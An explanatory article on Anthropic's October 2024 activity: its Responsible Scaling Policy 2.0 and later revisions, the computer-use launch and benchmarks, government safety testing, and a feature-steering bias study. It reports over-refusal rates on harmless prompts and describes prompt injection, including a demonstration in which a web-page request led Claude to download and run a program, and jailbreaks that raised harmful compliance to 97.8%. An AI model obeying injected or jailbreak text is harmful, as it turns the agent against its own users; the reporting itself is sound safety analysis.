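# Anthropic in October 2024: Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, computer use and "Machines of Loving Grace"

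## Anthropic in October 2024 and its revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, founded it in 2021 with several other former OpenAI employees. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model privately and remove its safety training, so a developer that worries about misuse has to guard them. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

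On 11 October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do. On 15 October the company replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a revised version. On 22 October it announced Claude 3.5 Haiku and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer through its screen. On 25 October its researchers reported mixed results from an attempt to reduce a model's biases by altering its internal activity. On 31 October the company urged governments to regulate AI within eighteen months.

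Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary safety policy that sets the conditions for releasing its models. The company adopted version 1.0 in September 2023, following a framework from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, it kept that promise but changed how it would decide when the promise applied.

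### Two thresholds and a watch list

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a Capability Threshold as a level of ability at which the existing safeguards are no longer enough, and Required Safeguards as the ones that must replace them. Anthropic sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. In October 2024 every Anthropic model, including the upgraded Sonnet, operated under ASL-2. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers but few others.

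One threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic compares that help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. The fixed date matters because, if each model were compared only with the one before it, many small gains could add up to a great deal of help without any single test detecting it. Anthropic admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and kept its list of worrying abilities confidential. A model past this threshold needs both ASL-3 standards.

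The other threshold covers AI research. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The company promised at least the ASL-3 security standard for such a model. It expected to also need security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves, and a written case about the risk that the model was pursuing goals its developers had not intended. It put off the details until a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic believed that a model below this checkpoint would also be below the research threshold.

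The policy set neither a threshold nor safeguards for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would instead consult experts and test models before or after release, since it could not yet say where a limit should lie and the same skills might help defenders. It left out persuasion because it considered the subject too poorly understood.

### From a new model to a decision

Full testing is slow, so Anthropic first does a quicker check of whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if it has at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques have built up. Effective compute measures training scale by counting better algorithms as well as raw computing operations, so a model with four times as much performs as well as the old one would have with four times the computing. The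 Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can also order full testing at their discretion.

In the comprehensive assessment, staff identify the most likely ways the model could lead to serious harm and test for the skills each would require. They test versions without safety training, because refusals could hide abilities that someone who stole the model, or a user with a clever enough prompt, would recover. They must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to elicit these abilities, and informally estimate how much results will improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month.

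Anthropic puts the results in a Capability Report, in which it must argue that the model is far enough from each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). If the two decide to release the model, they send their decision and the report to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also consults the Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy, but version 2.0 gave it no vote on releases.

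Under the policy, Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise, even if nobody has demonstrated a danger. It must then meet the ASL-3 standards and check that the model does not need ASL-4. In October 2024, Anthropic had not yet written the thresholds for ASL-4.

To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help towards a catastrophe from any generally available system, and that it would find and repair breaches quickly. On its policy page, Anthropic described four planned layers of defence: access controls, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). The security standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and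 the company's own employees. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups of similar skill. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy 5 to 10% of its staff.

If these safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If these are inadequate, Anthropic withdraws the model from use or, where security is the problem, deletes its weights. It also pauses the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard is in place. Because this pause depends only on security, Anthropic could continue training if it had secured its weights but could not yet prevent misuse, though it would have to hold back the release.

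### The arithmetic of "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic quantified the research threshold by asking whether one year could bring as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated the average by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 4.2 for the computing used to train leading models, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training.

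4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

This growth compounds, so two years' progress is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if effective compute rose, or looked set to rise, about a thousandfold in one year. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. A true value of 2 would put the threshold near 550, and a value of 4 would put it near 2,200.

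The same figures can be used to estimate how often the initial check would lead to full testing, though Anthropic did not publish this calculation. The policy tracks gains made after the main training by elapsed time, so they are left out here, and effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12, each year. At that rate a fourfold rise takes log 4 ÷ log 11.8, or 0.56 of a year, a little under seven months. At the historical pace, the fourfold and six-month triggers would therefore be reached at almost the same time. The fourfold trigger would lead to earlier testing mainly if progress sped up or Anthropic made one unusually large jump.

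### What Anthropic loosened

Version 1.0 required ASL-3 if a model showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running there. Version 2.0 made this ability only part of the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first considered, needed ASL-3, but it gave no evidence there for the change.

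Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case in the Capability Report because, it said, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped the sixfold buffer in effective compute that version 1.0 had required between a model that passed its tests and one that would be dangerous. It said the science of testing could not support confident predictions about such a margin. It lengthened the regular testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval made teams rush.

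Anthropic had recently failed to follow several of these rules, and it listed four lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The three-day delay hardly matters, but leaving out those techniques is more serious because it can make a model look weaker than it is, and the whole policy depends on avoiding that mistake. Anthropic thought a large underestimate unlikely and began to track such gaps.

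A little-noticed footnote that deserved more attention allowed Anthropic to lower its own Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did this, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

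### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The sharpest early objection came in an online discussion of the new policy. One critic argued that the first version had at least tried to set red lines, under which Anthropic would act if a model did well enough on certain tests. The critic objected that action now depended on the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan, based on tests that employees devised as they went along, and that a chief executive has a strong commercial reason to release models. The critic also asked why autonomous replication no longer counted as an ASL-3 ability, when the research threshold that had in effect replaced it described something much more dangerous.

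Another participant corrected part of this, noting that version 1.0 had not specified its tests in full detail either. Nor could the chief executive approve a model at will, since the report he receives must already contain a case that the model is below the threshold. He gains the power to refuse. The same participant did find a weakness in the interim measures, which Anthropic could apparently rely on indefinitely if the real ASL-3 standard proved unattainable. Version 1.0 had at least required a post-mortem and a change of policy after an emergency of that kind.

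The critic withdrew both points and apologised for reading too fast, but may have conceded too much on the first, because Anthropic's own changelog describes the old method as "prespecified evaluations". The main complaint still held. Version 1.0 set the pass mark for the autonomy test at half of the tasks, and an outsider could in principle have checked a result against it. Outsiders cannot check in the same way whether a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold. Anthropic replied, fairly, that a precise test of the wrong thing protects no one, but accepting that answer means trusting the people who apply the standard.

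### From version 2.1 to November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy twice more in 2025. Version 2.1, of 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the two parts of the research threshold into separate thresholds. In version 2.2, of 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard covers. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this.

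Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold, which was enough under the policy's burden of proof, though it had not established that the model had done so. This is the best evidence that version 2.0 could constrain the company, but Anthropic had narrowed a standard in the week before it first had to meet it, which was bound to look bad.

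The research threshold was harder to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The critic had made a similar point in 2024.

Anthropic published version 3.0, a complete rewrite, two weeks later, on 24 February. It dropped the commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, which GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* had lasted from the first version through 2.2. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of the policy, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), presents the change as the answer to a collective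 action problem in which careless developers set the pace if only careful ones stop. The old footnote on rivals had rested on the same reasoning, but as an exception for a case that might arise. By Anthropic's own account, no lone developer had yet paused while others raced ahead when the company rebuilt the policy around that case.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a statement of what it plans to do regardless of what others do, and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous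 reporting by staff and its existing ASL-3 protections, but stopped using ASLs to define safeguards for future models. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months, some of which outside reviewers must examine.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who had worked with METR on the original idea, defended the change. It said that one purpose of such policies had been to force developers to work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic now relies on its roadmap for this, but explicitly does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments. It is doubtful that these goals can create the same urgency, since missing one would cause the company some embarrassment, while missing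 a Required Safeguard under version 2.0 was supposed to stop a release.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 it said that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.2 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also changed the research threshold twice. The threshold is still two years' progress in one year, so if progress is normally ninefold a year, reaching it would take 81-fold progress. Since version 3.4, however, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if only AI tools keep it from slowing further.

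METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet" on whether the threshold had been met. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner pointed out that outsiders cannot assess this judgment because some of the forecasts behind it remain confidential.

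Under version 2.0, crossing the research threshold would have required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected at the time that it would also require protection against state-backed theft. Under version 3.4, the company plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and submit its risk reports to outside review, but it lists security against the strongest states only as a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did voluntarily pause the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he had also disclosed a training delay.

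## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and computer use

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, had been on sale since June 2024, and the October upgrade kept the same name, price and speed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the new version of Anthropic's smallest and fastest model. Anthropic also offered developers computer use, a new Sonnet capability, as an experiment. Until then, developers who wanted a model to carry out tasks had usually built special tools for it. Computer use lets the model work through the same screen and programs as a person.

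### From screenshot to mouse click

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for both models, illustrates this with a clerical job. A user has a spreadsheet of suppliers, a request form, and a portal for looking up suppliers open in three browser tabs. The user asks Claude to complete the form for each company in turn and to search the portal for anything missing from the spreadsheet.

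On launch day, the programmer Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that Anthropic hosted no machines for computer use, so developers had to supply their own. The developer's software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model decides what to do next, such as opening the tab with the form, and counts how many pixels across and down the screen that tab lies. It returns a command to click at that point. The software moves the mouse, clicks and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, Claude reads the fields on the form, finds that the spreadsheet has no email addresses, looks up the first company in the portal, and returns to fill in the form one field at a time. It must then submit the form and check that it went through before starting on the next company.

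The model's new skill was counting pixels to locate things on a screenshot. Willison noted that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this reliably, so they could not direct a mouse. The instructions Anthropic supplied with the tool show how fragile the process was. Anthropic told the model to consult a screenshot before moving the cursor, to aim for the middle of a button, and to wait and look again if a program was slow to open.

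According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, researchers trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety did not let it access the internet during training. They were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to apply this training to other software. It would also correct itself and try again when something blocked it.

Claude still used computers slowly and made many mistakes. It received a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it missed any notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. While staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another, it switched from a coding task to viewing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

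### What the launch scores measured

Anthropic reported gains on two benchmarks for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal.

| Benchmark | Sonnet, June 2024 | Sonnet, October 2024 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| TAU-bench, retail | 62.6% | 69.2% | 51.0% |
| TAU-bench, airline | 36.0% | 46.0% | 22.8% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model reads, edits and runs the code until it decides the problem is fixed, and the graders then apply tests that it cannot see. The best score on the public leaderboard had been 45.2%, so Sonnet's lead over its rivals was much smaller than its lead over its predecessor. Haiku's result was arguably more striking, since a small model had overtaken the June version of Sonnet. These scores are now far out of date. Agentpedia, a third-party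 site, lists 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

TAU-bench tests the model as a customer service agent. The model has to talk to a simulated customer, look up and change information in the company's systems, and follow the company's rules. The figures in the table are for a single attempt. Because businesses care about consistency, the benchmark also measures how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same case. Sonnet led on that measure too, for any number of attempts up to eight.

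Anthropic tested computer use on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a real desktop, including handling files, editing documents and moving information between applications. A script checks the final result. Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the next-best system's score as 7.8%, though the companion research post gives it as 7.7%. People complete 70 to 75%.

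With a limit of 50 steps instead of 15, Sonnet reached 22.0%. Anthropic had also improved the prompt for that run, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gain. Sonnet did worst on tasks that involved several applications, completing 10.9% of them even with the longer limit.

On 22 October Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku "later this month", but the model came out in early November. By 7 November, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) was treating both models as released. The first version of Haiku handled only text, so it could not read a screenshot. Anthropic had first said that Haiku would cost the same as its predecessor, which was $0.25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $1.25 per million that the model wrote. At release it charged four times as much, $1 and $5. On 3 December it cut the prices to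 $0.80 and $4, still more than three times the prices it first announced.

### OSWorld by late 2026

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each, and models now have little room left to improve on them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2% for August 2026.

The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators responded with a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 jobs take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim, for which the model must extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, find an employee's details in an old report, and react to a new email that changes the task halfway through. Strict scoring counts only jobs completed in full, while partial scoring gives credit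 for each of about 27 checkpoints per job. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the first tests, completed 20.6% of the jobs and earned a partial score of 54.8%. It and the other models lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They rarely failed at the clicking itself.

Scores have since risen quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives OSWorld 2.1 results for the model of that name, released on 9 November 2026, and for its main competitors. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. All four are partial scores on a subset of the jobs that runs offline, and partial scores can be much higher than strict ones. On a version of the test that Anthropic had modified, the previous model, Fable 5.1, had a partial score of 77.9% but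 completed only 41.7% of the jobs in full, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard. Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% therefore does not show that it finishes nine long jobs out of ten.

The models have also become faster. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor.

### The case that computer use was safe to release

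Anthropic's initial check under its policy did not require a full assessment of either new model. The company tested the upgraded Sonnet for dangerous abilities anyway, worked with METR on an independent assessment, and concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were still enough.

Anthropic reasoned that computer use mainly gave the model a new way to apply skills it already had. Someone trying to build a weapon would gain little from a model that could click through menus but lacked the specialist knowledge. A novice hacker might get Claude to run attack software, but Anthropic thought that anyone who needed this much help would know too little to pose an extreme threat. It also considered programming ability a more informative warning sign of dangerous autonomy than the ability to use a screen. This reasoning is plausible for catastrophes but does much less to rule out fraud and spam, which the company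 handled separately.

Anthropic's testers identified several possible abuses of computer use, including creating accounts in bulk, mass posting and evading age checks, and judged that none was imminent. Anthropic built classifiers to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. With a US election two weeks away, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

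The upgraded Sonnet was also more permissive in ordinary conversation. In Anthropic's tests, it correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the June version. It wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless prompts from the same collection, down from 11.0%. Anthropic's testers still found slightly less harm overall than with the June version.

### The joint test by the US and UK institutes

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, examined the upgraded Sonnet before its release and shared their findings with Anthropic. They published the findings on 19 November 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel testing of a model.

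Tests for dangerous abilities were mostly reassuring. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Sonnet solved 36% of the British institute's 14 apprentice-level hacking challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. On a public set of 40 challenges, the American institute found that Sonnet solved 32.5%, against 35%. Each gap amounts to a single challenge, with five solved against four in the British test and 13 against 14 in the American one.

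In biology, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of questions, but it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and proteins when given software for analysing sequences. Its clearest gains were in AI development and reasoning. On tasks to improve another AI model, it achieved on average 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model. On general reasoning, it scored 47% against 35%.

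The safeguards did badly against a jailbreak that the British institute had written for the June version and reused unchanged. In the full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the new Sonnet complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public collection on the first try, and with 97.8% within five tries. When Sonnet acted as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* treated the findings on biology and safeguards as evidence of "significant shortcomings" that raised alarming questions about AI safety.

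That criticism is fair about everyday misuse, though the institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The criticism barely weakens the ASL-2 finding. Anthropic's policy already assumed that a determined user could get past refusals, so the finding depended on what the model could do.

The joint test hardly covered computer use. The institutes gave their agents a command line, a Python interpreter, tools for handling files and, for hacking tasks, software for reverse-engineering programs. None of these let the model look at a screen and click. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its launch announcement, but the results provide almost no evidence about computer use, the new feature. The institutes also warned against treating their results as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

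### Was it safer to start early?

Anthropic also argued that it was better to introduce computer use, though unreliable, while models were still weak, so that the company could start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Future models would need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards, and computer use might make their risks worse.

Anthropic's main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads in order to divert it from its user's request. The victim is the user, because a model that browses the web for someone constantly reads text from strangers and may also have access to that person's files and accounts. Anthropic had trained both models to resist such attacks but did not publish how often the attacks succeeded. It admitted in its documentation that Claude would sometimes follow commands on a web page or in an image even when they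 conflicted with the user's instructions. It advised developers to run Claude on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, with little sensitive data and access only to the websites it needed. It also recommended that a person oversee sensitive tasks.

Willison saw "very obvious safety and security concerns" on the first day. He soon added a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had put a plainly worded request on a web page and got Claude to download and run a program. Anthropic had asked for this kind of early feedback, but the demonstration mostly confirmed a danger the company had already described. It also showed how much the release's safety depended on developers following the advice about isolated machines.

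The timing did not work out as well as Anthropic had hoped, because the stakes rose before it had a solution to prompt injection. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, seven months after the launch. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". Anthropic could reply that it would have been further behind without the head start, which is impossible to test. It could have hired outsiders to attack a private version first, although they would probably have tried a narrower range of attacks than the public did.

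Defences improved a great deal. OwnYourAI, a vendor that republished much of Anthropic's post, reported that attackers who adapt their methods succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 1% of the time. Even a rate that low matters for an agent that spends all day on the web. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred attacks succeeded.

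The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had even better figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it could also occur by luck if the true rate were as high as 2%. Anthropic published no comparable figure for October 2024, so it is unknown how much the results have improved since then, or how much of the improvement came from releasing early.

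Models that better resist hidden instructions have also not necessarily become better at refusing malicious users. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

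## The feature-steering study: reducing bias by changing a model's internal state

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, Esin Durmus and 15 colleagues tested whether they could make a model less biased by changing its internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some changes reduced bias with little downside, but others also altered answers on subjects that seemed unrelated.

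### How an autoencoder finds features

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. This list is the model's internal state at that point and can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. A single number usually has no clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. A model can have far more features than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other.

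Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet that May. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate two-layer network that breaks an internal state into parts and then rebuilds it. They applied it to the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The autoencoder's first layer gives each feature i an activity fᵢ, which is either zero or positive. Its second layer multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by that activity and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset b, to approximate the original state x:

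x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. The penalty pushes most activities to zero, so a few features have to account for each state.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. The states rebuilt from the features captured at least 65% of the variation in the original states, so up to 35% of that variation may lie outside the features. Automated methods gave each feature a short label describing the texts in which it was active.

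### Turning a feature up or down

To steer the model, researchers fix a feature's activity at a chosen value and let the later layers continue from the altered state. Templeton and colleagues expressed that value as a multiple of mᵢ, the feature's highest activity in the autoencoder's training data. For a steering factor s, they replaced fᵢ with s × mᵢ and kept whatever part of the state the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The new state is:

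x′ = x + (s × mᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

A factor of 5 therefore holds the feature at five times its highest recorded level on every token. A negative factor pushes the state in the opposite direction, which never happens naturally because a feature's activity cannot fall below zero. The October study describes steering more simply, as adding a constant in the feature's direction, and refers readers to the May paper for details. The two descriptions are equivalent when the feature was inactive before steering.

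Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting effect. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time without changing the related features that normally accompany it. When they set the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to around a hundred times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Striking examples like the bridge could not show how reliably steering worked or what else it changed, and the October study was designed to measure both.

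### What 29 features did

Durmus and colleagues chose 29 features from the 34-million-feature autoencoder, whose labels covered topics including age, gender, race, disability, political views and neutrality. They tried nine steering factors from −20 to 20, a range they called arbitrary. To see whether steering damaged the model, they tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They had the model answer each question ten times and counted how often it chose each option.

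Accuracy held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic was surprised that the same range suited all 29 features. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024) illustrates the damage. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, and steered the feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered versions with both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing had historically been a female profession. At 12, it ignored the request and talked about women in elementary teaching.

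The team measured social bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 questions about nine kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, *BBQ*, 2021). One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old running a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. Another version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, to test whether the model follows the stereotype despite the facts. Bias scores run from −100 to 100, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), and a score near zero means little bias.

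Turning "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Despite the feature's name, the rise in gender bias is consistent with the May paper, which had shown that amplifying this feature made the model favour "she" for a nurse, the kind of assumption BBQ counts as bias. The rise in age bias is harder to explain, because the feature is not necessarily active in text about age. Anthropic called this an off-target effect, meaning a change in behaviour on a subject other than the feature's own.

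The team found a larger off-target effect in multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature chosen for immigration raised it by only 3.9%. The appendix describes the immigration feature as active for the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. This narrow focus may partly explain its weak effect.

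All the changes in the political answers are in percentage points. The study describes a fall from 25% to almost nothing as a decrease of 25%, though the relative decrease is close to 100%. The BBQ changes are probably in points too, because the appendix plots the bias scores on a scale from 0 to 40%, but the study doesn't specify the unit. Most of the figures compare a model steered one way with a model steered the other way, so the change from the unsteered model, at a factor of 0, could be much smaller.

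Turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias on all nine BBQ dimensions, as the researchers had hoped. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17 points and the disability score by 7, but the overall score by only about 3. It left accuracy on BBQ unchanged, whereas raising the neutrality feature reduced it slightly. This loss is not surprising, because a model that leans towards "cannot be determined" will look less biased when that answer is right but do worse when the text identifies someone.

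### Why the label does not predict the effect

An autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's internal state, and its training doesn't take into account what the model will say next. The researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it. These texts show what subject the feature relates to but not how it will affect the output, so a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" could as easily lead the model to apply a stereotype as to avoid one. Anthropic concluded that there was no inherent reason for a feature's activating contexts to match its effect on the output.

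The geometry of the features may also contribute, though the study did not test this. Because features outnumber dimensions, their directions overlap slightly. Pushing the state along one direction therefore also moves it along others, in proportion to the size of the push and the overlap. Each overlap is tiny, but a push of five times a feature's natural maximum is large, and later layers may respond to several of the resulting small shifts at once.

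Anthropic acknowledged several limits of the study. It had examined only 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions, which don't represent real conversations well. Sampling ten answers per question also gave noisy estimates. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two options, the standard error for one question is about 16 percentage points, although averaging over many questions reduces it. The researchers had steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so they may have changed how it understood the question. They suggested steering the model only while it answered, rescaling features already active, or changing a feature only when another was active.

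### Prompts had side effects too

Off-target effects would be a strong argument against steering if a written instruction could avoid them. In a small test of this, reported in the appendix, the team gave the model one of five descriptions of its views on abortion and then asked it both sets of political questions.

| View described in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
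|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
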